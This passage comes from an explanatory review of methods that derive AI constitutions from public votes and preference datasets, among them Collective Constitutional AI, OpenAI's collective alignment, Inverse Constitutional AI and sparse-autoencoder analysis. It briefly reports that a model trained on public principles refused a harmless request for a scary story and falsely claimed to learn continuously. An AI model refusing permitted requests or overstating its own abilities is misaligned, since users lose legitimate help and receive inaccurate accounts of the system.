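This score multiplies the estimated probabilities, one for each group $g$, that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other, and a statement has 95% support in the larger group and 50% in the smaller. Overall support is 80%, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement with 80% support in both groups would score 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

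The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, to keep the two constitutions comparable. This put the cutoff at 0.723, which a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to reach. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a judge model, which produced 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

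*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. That is partly addressed by the scoring, since either group could block a statement by mostly rejecting it. But the scoring protects only groups that Polis detects. People who object to a statement on unusual religious grounds, for example, would be counted in one of the two large groups, and the statement could easily pass without their support.

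The rule also favours statements that hardly anyone could oppose. Under principles in the final list, the judge model chooses the response that "has the most good qualities", is "most acceptable" or is "more convenient". Such principles offer little help in choosing between two real answers. The rule excluded one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A chatbot may have to deal with this conflict, and the constitution leaves it to the model to resolve.

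Principles with broad support can still conflict. One principle favours the response most likely to go along with questions "without filter", and another forbids advice on unlawful acts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts and weighted all the principles equally, although some probably mattered more to people than others.

### A model trained on the public's principles

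To test the effect of the public's constitution, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their principles. One used the public's 75 and the other used the 58 that Anthropic had published for Claude. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of it encouraged good behaviour instead of discouraging bad behaviour.

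The models performed almost equally on a test of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Ratings from people who chatted with both showed no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant difference in harm. The paper's table labels the harm score "harmfulness", but its text treats it as harmlessness, so it isn't clear which model was less harmful.

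The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the principle about accessibility.

On a test built from opinion surveys, the public model's answers matched Americans' answers slightly less closely than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give opinions. Participants may have wanted that, since they had voted for impartiality. So how closely a model's opinions match the public's is a poor way to judge a constitution drawn from the public.

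*C3AI* points out that nobody had checked whether the public model followed each principle. But Huang and colleagues give some examples of its behaviour, using prompts they wrote to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model said it had no view.

Other examples are less encouraging. One of the public's principles favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously. The other model said it couldn't learn from new information after training. The voters probably wanted a chatbot that corrects its errors, but the judge model could reward only answers that sounded as if the chatbot did this. Another principle favours the response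 that is "least scary", and the public model refused to tell a scary story about death when a user asked for one.

Some participants might have reworded the principles if they had seen these answers before voting. This resembles criteria drift, except that the voters had no outputs to learn from. Huang and colleagues suggest that future participants see examples of model behaviour and discuss the statements with each other.

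### Public input to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's pilot studies with around 1,000 people informed some changes to its Model Spec, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later effort, which began by having about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each review five to 20 prompts on subjects where the best behaviour is debatable. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, three of which OpenAI had generated to cover a range of realistic opinions. They also explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their native language.

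OpenAI compared these rankings with its existing rules by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec. OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on human preference data, which may account for some of the agreement, and a different model might rank the answers differently under the same rules.

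OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the first, which was automated, a reasoning model studied the rankings and explanations, proposed changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response if OpenAI consulted far more people.

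OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, practical constraints and changes already under way. The company adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines for generating political content, but did not adopt proposals on political content tailored to particular audiences or on erotica for adults.

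OpenAI has a reasonable argument for not simply following the rankings. Participants ranked the answers to one prompt at a time and did not have to consider wider effects on society. A single persuasive message can look harmless even if millions of them, each aimed at a different voter, would not. But not being bound by the rankings also let the company make the final decision on subjects where the public disagreed with it. In Huang and colleagues' project, researchers chose the scoring formula and the cutoff, but the votes then determined which statements were kept.

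OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, and acknowledges that it may have misread what they meant. It also acknowledges that to find out, it would need to ask people about the changes and their effects on the model. The automated version used a weaker test, which was whether a new rule helped a model reproduce the rankings. Researchers can apply that test just as well to choices people made years ago.

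## Extracting principles from a preference dataset

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) reverses Constitutional AI by starting with people's recorded choices and searching for a constitution, a set of principles that help a model reproduce those choices. Findeis and colleagues released the method in 2024 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

### The problem as a formula

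Findeis and colleagues define the best constitution as the solution to

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \left\{\text{agreement}\left(p_o,\ p_M(c)\right)\ \text{ s.t. }\ |c| \le n\right\}$$

Here $c$ is a constitution, $|c|$ is the number of principles in it, and $n$ is the maximum number allowed. The recorded choices are $p_o$, and $p_M(c)$ are the choices a language model $M$ makes with the constitution in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the model's choice matches the recorded one. The task is therefore to find the list of at most $n$ principles that lets the model reproduce the most recorded choices.

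The list is usually limited to five rules, so each rule has to account for many choices, and some choices won't fit any of them. Without a limit, the list could contain a separate rule for every pair, which would reproduce the dataset without helping a reader understand it.

The formula also includes the model, so it scores a constitution together with its executor, which is whatever turns the constitution into decisions. In ICAI the executor is a judge model that reads the whole list of principles, but it could also be a simple procedure such as a majority vote among the principles.

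Three measures come up repeatedly in this research. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, give formal definitions, which amount to the following:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{pairs to which the principle applies}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$$\text{principle accuracy} = \frac{\text{covered pairs on which the principle favours the chosen answer}}{\text{covered pairs}}$$

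$$\text{reconstruction accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs on which the executor picks the chosen answer}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Coverage, which Findeis and colleagues call relevance, and principle accuracy each describe a single principle. Reconstruction accuracy describes a constitution together with its executor, and is the agreement in the formula above. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. A principle that scores well below this is still informative, because people tend to choose the opposite of what it recommends.

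### Five steps from choices to principles

Because nobody can try every possible list of English sentences, ICAI collects candidate principles, tests each one, and keeps those that do best. This should produce a good list, but not necessarily the best one.

In the first step, a language model reads one pair of answers and the annotator's choice, then proposes rules that might explain that choice. Each rule has at most ten words and begins "Select the response that". From the woman's click on the shorter Lisbon reply, the model might propose "Select the response that asks about the user's interests" or "Select the response that is more concise".

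By default, ICAI does this with two prompts. One asks for the most likely explanations of the annotator's choice. The other tells the model that the annotator was trying to find bad answers, and asks for rules that pick out bad traits. That claim is usually false, but Findeis and colleagues found it difficult to get a varied enough set of rules from a single prompt. A model asked why someone liked an answer will probably suggest respectable reasons, such as clarity. The misleading prompt makes it suggest less flattering ones, such as a preference for overly long answers, and the later steps can check whether these fit the data.

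Because the model works through the pairs separately, it proposes many near-identical rules. The second step groups them. An embedding model converts each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the k-means algorithm sorts them into $k$ clusters. The third step picks one rule at random from each cluster and discards the rest. The value of $k$ determines how many rules ICAI tests and how much computation the testing takes. If $k$ is too low, a good rule may share a cluster with several others and be discarded before testing, but a high $k$ leaves some duplicates.

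The fourth step tests the surviving rules against the whole dataset. A language model reads two answers and a batch of rules, without being told which answer the person chose. For each rule, it votes for the answer the rule favors, A or B, or replies "None" if the rule doesn't apply. ICAI then counts how often each rule's votes matched the recorded choices. Putting several rules in one request saves money, but the model's vote on one rule could influence its vote on the next. Findeis and colleagues expected this to matter little for comparisons between two answers. Later versions of their code collect repeated votes by default to improve vote quality.

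The final step removes rules that don't help to reproduce the choices, along with any that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and puts the top $n$ in the constitution. Researchers can also cluster the highest-ranked rules again and take the best from each cluster, so that the list doesn't repeat the same idea.

Other researchers have tried to improve parts of this process. For example, *Democratic ICAI* replaces the single round of explanations with a debate between personas.

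### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a travel company has stored 100 choices between chatbot answers, and ICAI has narrowed its candidate rules to four. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Select the response that... | Applies to | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Net votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks about interests before planning | 60 | 40 | 20 | 67% | +20 |
| gives prices | 20 | 17 | 3 | 85% | +14 |
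| is more concise | 90 | 50 | 40 | 56% | +10 |
| warns about unsafe areas | 8 | 8 | 0 | 100% | +8 |

The rule about interests comes first, although the rule about prices is right more often when it applies. The ranking rewards both coverage and accuracy, and for a dataset of $N$ pairs the relationship is

$$\frac{\text{net votes}}{N} = \text{coverage} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

For the first rule, this gives 0.60 × (2 × 0.667 − 1) = 0.20, or 20 net votes per 100 pairs.

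The rule about unsafe areas was right every time, but ICAI drops it because it covers only 8% of the pairs. This is sensible because a rule that was right only by chance, half the time, would still have a 1 in 256 chance of getting eight out of eight. If the researchers tested 400 such rules, each on eight pairs, they could expect one or two perfect scores.

But the threshold is a percentage, so the number of pairs a rule must cover grows with the dataset. With 10,000 pairs, a rule that covered 8% of them would apply to 800. Even if it got all 800 right, which could not plausibly be luck, ICAI would drop it at the default setting. The filter may therefore remove the little evidence a dataset contains about the rare but serious harms that concern Bell and colleagues. A researcher who cares about these harms should lower the threshold and require a minimum number of pairs instead.

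The ranking also scores each rule separately. The rule about interests is wrong on 20 pairs, and the most useful addition would be a rule that corrects those mistakes. The net votes don't show whether the rule about prices does this or is right mainly on pairs that the first rule already gets right. If the two rules conflict on a new pair, the list doesn't specify which takes priority, so the judge model has to decide.

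### Finding rules the researchers had planted

Findeis and colleagues first tried ICAI on artificial data, where they knew the rules behind the choices. They created three datasets of 30 pairs, each based on three rules with ten pairs per rule. One dataset used arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry. Another used conventional preferences for truthful, helpful and polite answers. The third reversed the conventional choices, so the rude or false answer was always preferred.

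They used the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran each experiment six times. The table compares how often the judge model reproduced the choices when given an extracted constitution and when only asked to pick the better answer.

| Artificial dataset | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | 38% | 87% |
| Conventional preferences | 100% | 92% |
| Reversed preferences | 0% | 84% |

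The constitutions helped a great deal where the judge model had no reason to guess the rule or would have guessed the opposite. But the researchers tested the constitutions on the same 30 pairs they had extracted them from, so the results only show that the method can work.

In a separate check, reconstruction accuracy rose with the number of principles, from 52% with one to 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three rules had produced the data, so a perfect method would have needed only three principles. ICAI needed more because it sometimes described one rule twice and missed another.

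One of the arbitrary tastes also shows how an extracted constitution can help check a dataset. According to the paper, the data favoured green T-shirts over blue ones. But the best-performing constitution contained two principles in favour of blue, and the best run reproduced 97% of the choices. A constitution that was wrong about colour should have failed on most of the ten T-shirt pairs and scored no more than about 67%. Most likely, the data favoured blue and the paper describes the rule the wrong way round.

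### Original and flipped human choices

The researchers then used AlpacaEval, which has four human judgments per pair. They took the majority choice and broke ties at random. In each of six runs, they extracted a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on another 65. They also repeated the experiment with every choice flipped, so that the rejected answer counted as the winner. Here, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o both extracted the constitutions and acted as the judge model.

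| AlpacaEval choices | Pairs for extraction | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 73% | 68% |
| Flipped | 65 | 27% | 66% |
| Flipped | 324 | 34% | 61% |

On the original choices, adding a constitution made GPT-4o slightly less accurate. The difference is fewer than three of the 65 pairs, so it may be partly due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

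This would be expected if the judge model's preferences already match most people's. GPT-4o's developers trained it on human preferences that were probably much like these, so telling it to prefer practical examples adds little. Some of the remaining disagreements also come from pairs on which the human annotators tied and the researchers picked a winner at random, which no short list of rules could predict.

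A constitution can even make a judge less accurate. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o focused on its few principles and neglected subtler considerations. They also prompted it to choose randomly when no principle applied. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the principles cover 80% of pairs and the judge is right on 75% of those. If it chooses randomly on the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.70. A judge that used its own sense of quality on the remaining pairs would do better. In practice GPT-4o probably did some of this, and the researchers say the prompt leaves room for it.

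High reconstruction accuracy on ordinary data is weak evidence for a constitution, because the judge model scores 73% with no principles. It would probably score about the same with an empty principle such as "select the better response".

The flipped choices are a harder test because the judge has to get the information about preferences from the constitution. Its score on unseen pairs rose from 27% to 66%, so the constitutions did contain some of that information. But the experiment also makes the task easier, since one fact, that the worse answer wins, explains the whole dataset. When the researchers simply reversed each verdict the judge gave without a constitution, the score was 72%, higher than with the extracted principles.

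The constitution that did best on the flipped choices favours answers that contain "incorrect or nonsensical logic" and use less engaging language. Findeis and colleagues think a few such rules may bring out an "opposite persona" in the model, which then prefers bad answers even on pairs that the rules don't cover. If so, the 66% measures how well the constitution conveyed that one idea, not whether each of its five principles is correct.

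The result also depended on which model applied the principles. With the constitutions GPT-4o had written, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 39% on the flipped choices, barely more than the 36% it scored without them. The researchers also gave one of the most successful constitutions to two Anthropic models from 2024. Claude 3 Opus improved from 24% to 59% and Claude 3 Haiku from 37% to 60%, while GPT-4o reached 70% with the same list. All these models are now old, but when Clifford and colleagues retested ICAI with newer ones, judge models still reproduced only about two-thirds of people's original choices.

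ICAI needs little data compared with a reward model. Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned PairRM, a small reward model, on the same flipped choices. It reached 38% with the smaller training set and 50% with the larger one, compared with 66% and 61% for the constitutions. The comparison favours ICAI, because developers normally train reward models on far more data. The researchers accept that a reward model with enough data might outperform ICAI.

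They also tried using a small set of human choices to label a larger set of pairs. They extracted constitutions from 100 choices about helpfulness and 100 about harmlessness, and tested each on 1,000 new pairs. Each constitution did better than the judge model's default verdicts on its own kind of data, but neither worked well on the other kind. Every harmlessness constitution included a principle against promoting illegal actions, while the helpfulness ones often concerned tone and engagement. A developer who mixed the two datasets before extracting principles might get a list that described neither set of choices well.

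### Which steps matter

To see what each step contributes, the researchers removed or changed steps and measured reconstruction accuracy again. This table shows averages over six runs.

| Version | Arbitrary tastes | Conventional | Reversed | AlpacaEval, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87% | 92% | 84% | 66% |
| One neutral prompt for generating rules | 82% | 89% | 63% | 66% |
| Five pairs at a time for generating rules | 83% | 98% | 69% | 72% |
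| Duplicates left in | 80% | 94% | 84% | 70% |
| No testing or filtering | 52% | 69% | 31% | 41% |

Removing the tests hurt performance by far the most. Without them, ICAI picks its principles at random from the clusters, and many of these come from the prompt that asks for bad traits. A plausible explanation of one choice is often wrong about most of the others, and a language model can't tell from a single pair which explanations will hold for the rest. On both sets of reversed choices, the untested constitutions did worse than chance, presumably because the judge model relied on its own preferences.

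The other changes had mixed effects, and results often varied widely between runs. Leaving duplicates in seemed to help on the flipped AlpacaEval choices. Findeis and colleagues think that repeating a principle may help overcome a model's resistance to it. But for two of the artificial datasets, their discussion of duplicates contradicts the figures in their table, so this part of the study doesn't support a firm conclusion.

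### Constitutions for individuals and groups

Averaging preferences can hide disagreement between people, so Findeis and colleagues used Chatbot Arena data to generate personal constitutions for two users with different preferences. One user had made 12 choices and the other nine. The researchers changed the prompts to ask for more specific rules, told the judge model not to follow its own opinion, and extracted three principles for each user.

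GPT-4o reproduced 93% of the first user's choices when given that user's constitution, and 83% when given either no constitution or the second user's. It reproduced 94% of the second user's choices with that user's constitution, 89% with none and 80% with the first user's.

These gains look larger as percentages than as counts. A personal constitution gained about one choice out of 12 for the first user and half a choice out of nine for the second, averaged over six runs. The researchers also had too few choices to set any aside for testing. One of the first user's constitutions favours answers that explain the word "plagiarism" and avoid errors about dates. The plagiarism rule fits one of the user's past conversations but would rarely help a chatbot in a new one. The second user's constitutions favour stories with proper endings, which seems more like a lasting preference.

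The experiment on groups used PRISM. The PRISM paper had reported, without explaining why, that people born in one region ranked Mistral 7B unusually high and people born in another ranked Llama 2 7B unusually low. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which members of the first group had preferred Mistral to another model, and 80 in which members of the second had rejected Llama. Again, they tested each constitution on the pairs it came from.

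| Choices | No constitution | First group's constitution | Second group's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (30 pairs) | 58% | 77% | 50% |
| Second group (80 pairs) | 57% | 38% | 61% |

The first group's constitutions mostly favor concise answers without repetition. The second group's are more varied and often favor more detail. Findeis and colleagues offer the constitutions as possible explanations of the two groups' rankings.

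The way the researchers selected the data makes this hard to judge. Mistral wrote the winning answer in all 30 of the first group's pairs, so any rule that favoured Mistral's style would get every pair right. If Mistral's answers were simply shorter than those of other models, ICAI would produce a principle favouring concision even if the group liked Mistral's answers for their accuracy or tone. To test the explanation, the researchers would need to check whether this group also preferred shorter answers when neither came from Mistral, and whether it did so more than other people.

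Claims about what people from a region want can also do harm. Findeis and colleagues warn that several explanations may fit the same data, and that someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice. People from that region may never learn that somebody has written a principle about them.

### Length, lists and other biases

ICAI is more reliable when it describes a large dataset as a whole. To look for biases, the researchers generated and tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, then hand-picked the ones that seemed to describe a questionable preference. They tested these on more than 13,000 pairs with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model. The table gives each principle's accuracy, with its coverage in brackets.

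| Select the response that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| contains redundant information | 45% (7%) | 40% (13%) | 35% (3%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| is overly general and vague | 30% (16%) | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

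People tended to choose the longer answer in Chatbot Arena and PRISM. In AlpacaEval they chose it 52% of the time, which is close enough to 50% to be chance. They favoured numbered lists in all three datasets.

The figures don't show that people like overly long answers, although the wording of the first principle suggests it. GPT-4o mini applied the principle to 97% of pairs in two of the datasets, and it is very unlikely that nearly every pair contained an overly long answer. It probably just picked the longer answer in each pair. Annotators also tended to reject answers with redundant information, so they may have wanted the extra content that longer answers often provide. A developer who copied the principle into a chatbot's prompt would be asking for padding that these annotators seem to have disliked.

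Annotators in the PRISM dataset tended to choose the answer that put neutrality above information, while those in Chatbot Arena tended to reject it. This difference may reflect the topics more than the people, because PRISM's conversations concentrate on controversial subjects, where people may want a chatbot to stay neutral. The neutrality principle applied to nearly half of PRISM's conversations. A constitution extracted from PRISM could make a chatbot evasive even when someone asks for a recipe, because the principle doesn't specify when people wanted neutrality.

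In a follow-up, *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used ICAI's testing step with a newer voting model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured each trait's "strength", which is its coverage multiplied by its agreement with people's choices beyond chance. As they calculate it, this equals ICAI's net votes divided by the number of pairs. In 10,000 choices from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17 and greater length 0.16, ahead of factual correctness at 0.11. Length scored about 0.14 by the same measure in the original study, so the finding doesn't depend on a single voting model.

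The follow-up also used MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs. Length had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suggest that non-experts and models may rely more on simple cues. These differences mean that some of what looks like a general human taste in a preference dataset depends on who annotated it.

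A developer who finds an unwanted preference can delete it from the constitution and have a judge model relabel the data, or can remove or rebalance the pairs that support it. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the data contains none. Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of bias about gender or minorities, but they don't conclude that the data is free of it. Such biases may affect only a small share of pairs, in which case the coverage threshold would probably keep them out of the constitution.

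### Why a matching rule may not be the annotator's reason

Findeis and colleagues note that a principle can predict people's choices without having caused them. Half of their constitutions for the original AlpacaEval choices included a principle favouring verbose or redundant answers. They doubt that any annotator consciously followed such a rule. More likely, people chose answers that explained more, and these answers were often repetitive, so the voting model linked repetition to their choices.

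Different lists can also predict the choices almost equally well. In the six runs on the original AlpacaEval choices, GPT-4o's accuracy with a constitution ranged from 63% to 72%, a gap of about six pairs out of 65. The best constitution favours redundant information, detail and practical examples, while the worst favours a neutral tone, correct spelling and a sense of personal experience. They share only one principle, about problem-solving and critical thinking. Each run used a different sample of pairs, which accounts for some of the variation. But someone who ran ICAI once could get either list and take it as a description of what people value.

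The researchers' software displays a warning about misinterpretation whenever it generates a constitution. A principle that matches the annotators' choices can still matter even if none of them had it in mind. A reward model trained on the same data could also learn to favour redundant answers, and a chatbot trained with that reward model would then produce more of them. The annotators' real reasons may not be needed to predict what a model will learn from a dataset, but they are needed to write rules that people would recognise as their own.

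## Other ways of finding the criteria in a dataset

ICAI generates each candidate rule from a single pair of answers, so a rule may fit that pair and hardly any other. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) report one such rule from their own runs: "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). ICAI's later steps can discard such a rule but can't rewrite it, and by then the random choice within each cluster may have removed a better one.

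Some researchers have tried to fix this by changing one step of ICAI. Others look for patterns in the data first and then put them into words, or measure traits chosen in advance.

### Grouping choices before writing rules

One approach is to group choices that seem to share a reason and write one rule for each group. Timothy Kostolansky (2024) tried this in an MIT thesis, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a month before Findeis and colleagues released their method of the same name. Kostolansky converted each preference pair into an embedding, clustered the embeddings, had a language model write a principle for each cluster, and tested the principles on held-out pairs. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and from a copy in which Kostolansky changed the choices to follow known principles.

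The clusters were coherent, but they grouped pairs by topic instead of by preference, and Kostolansky concludes that the approach failed to extract a constitution. Questions about cooking have similar embeddings, so a principle for the cooking cluster would have to explain choices that people made for unrelated reasons. A question about cooking and one about tax have dissimilar embeddings, even if the annotator picked the shorter answer both times.

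Henneking and Beger also group pairs first, but they subtract the embedding of one answer from that of the other and cluster the differences. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so much of the topic should cancel out. They do this with three embedding models, one each for content, style and sentiment, and keep the most promising clusters. They then give the language model three pairs from a cluster at once, and it proposes rules that would explain all of them. On artificial data with known rules, at least two of the three pairs in each of the best groups shared a rule.

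### More general rules

Henneking and Beger's simpler version of their method keeps ICAI's order of steps but changes the prompt to ask for more general rules, as Clifford and colleagues also do. Instead of choosing a rule at random from each cluster, it chooses the one closest to the cluster's centre. A rule about hot sauce probably lies near the edge of its cluster, so this should usually leave it out.

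They compared both versions with ICAI on unseen pairs. As a control, they also gave the judge model unrelated rules, such as a rule to prefer cats to dogs.

| Data | ICAI | General rules, central picks | Pairs grouped first as well | Unrelated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 92.00% | 94.00% | 93.00% | 62.50% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.20% | 73.80% | 76.20% | 46.95% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% | 56.60% |

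The artificial test set has only 50 pairs, so a gain of two percentage points there is one pair. The gain of five percentage points on UltraFeedback is more substantial, at 25 pairs out of 500. But Henneking and Beger kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and UltraFeedback's ratings come from a language model.

On HH-RLHF, where people made the choices, neither change made any difference, and the extracted rules beat the unrelated ones by only four points. Henneking and Beger attribute this to the subtle differences between the answers, which even people struggle to tell apart without seeing the labels. The changes therefore helped on pairs with a clear winner, which least need explaining.

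When Henneking and Beger added UltraFeedback's ratings to the prompt that generates rules, the simpler version reached 76.8%, a slightly larger gain than it got from grouping the pairs. Where ratings exist, adding them takes almost no extra work, while grouping requires embedding every pair three times. A dataset of plain clicks, like the one containing the Lisbon choice, has no ratings to add.

### A debate about each choice

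In *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays several personas that debate why one answer won, and the method draws principles from their competing arguments. For the Lisbon click, one persona might argue that the user wanted someone to ask about her interests, and another that she had no time to read an itinerary. A model that explains the choice only once might give just the first reason it generates.

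In tests on MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, two sets of preferences about creative work, the method reportedly predicted choices better on average than other methods based on principles and than prompting a model to deliberate. Debate probably suits creative work because readers can like a story for many reasons at once, so the gain may be smaller for factual questions.

They applied the principles with both a decision tree and a judge model. A decision tree is a fixed sequence of tests, so anyone can trace which principles led to a choice, which is much harder with a judge model.

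Language models also preferred the resulting constitutions, but this is weak evidence that people would. A debate also adds no evidence about the annotator. It produces more guesses, which still have to be tested against the recorded choices.

### Finding features before naming them

Kostolansky suggested sparse dictionary learning for future work, and *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this kind, a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild a list of numbers, such as an embedding, from a few features in a fixed set. Because it can use only a few features at a time, each one tends to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the use of emojis.

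The researchers subtract the embeddings of the two answers, as Henneking and Beger do, and train an autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.

The features have no names at this stage. To describe one, GPT-5 looks at five pairs with high values for that feature and writes a short phrase for what separates the answers. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the phrase better. The researchers do this for five candidate phrases, keep the one whose judgments correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant. On average, they keep about 20 of the 32 features.

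People's choices enter only in the last step, a logistic regression that estimates how each feature affects the result:

$$\Pr(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the answers, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The researchers fit $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ to the data and scale $z_j$ so that one unit is one standard deviation. If $\beta_j$ were −0.4, one more unit of the feature would multiply the odds of A winning by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67, so an even chance would fall to about 40%.

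Including $\ell$ separates a feature's effect from the effect of length. With ICAI, a rule favouring practical examples can score well merely because answers with examples are longer.

### What the features revealed

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results, with changes in win rate in percentage points.

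| Dataset | The answer... | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | gives advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
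| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

ICAI had already found that PRISM's annotators preferred neutral answers, but these annotators also disliked answers that took no position at all. They seem to have wanted the chatbot to discuss abortion or religion and present more than one view.

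Annotators for HH-RLHF tended to prefer immediate advice over clarifying questions. A developer who relied on this dataset would probably never arrive at the VacationBot user's rule that the bot should ask questions before giving an itinerary.

The datasets also conflict. Chatbot Arena's users voted against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred an answer that refused an unethical request. Reddit and Chatbot Arena users favored answers with flippant jokes, but HH-RLHF's annotators preferred answers without them. Developers often mix such datasets for training, so a model may learn from contradictory preferences.

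Because the autoencoder doesn't need anyone's choices, it can also show what a dataset can measure before anyone labels it. If both travel replies in every pair had asked about the user's interests, annotators' choices couldn't show whether people like such questions. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and these answers differed mostly in tone, style and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with "diverse values", so its answers differed more in content.

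The method also detects disagreement between annotators. In Community Alignment, annotators overall strongly favored bulleted lists over paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers then used up to 16 of each annotator's conversations to adjust predictions for that person, on this feature alone. The improvement was at most 1.1%, but unlike ICAI's personal constitutions, it held up on conversations set aside for testing.

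### Checking the descriptions

Movva and colleagues checked their method against 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment that it had not used. GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active for the pair of answers being explained. Four inactive features chosen at random matched 33.3% of the time, so about half of the apparent matches could be due to vague wording. Wu's experiment with swapped answers also gives reason to doubt that the explanations are a perfect standard.

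They also tested how well the features predict choices, using a measure called AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 and a trained reward model averaged 0.766. The features captured 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The list therefore misses much of what drove choices in HH-RLHF, and someone who read only the descriptions couldn't tell.

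Three outside machine learning researchers rated 47 features that predicted choices and found all 47 clear and 41 helpful. However, a feature's description can be clear and still fit the feature loosely. The average correlation between features and their descriptions was only 0.33, and the researchers recommend reading the underlying pairs before drawing conclusions.

Annotators in Community Alignment seem to dislike any mention of the environment, although 75% of them identify as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. The autoencoder is given only the answers, not the prompts, so it can't learn that a remark about sustainability is welcome in one conversation and out of place in another. For the same reason, it can't find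 conditional principles like those ConstitutionMaker's users wrote.

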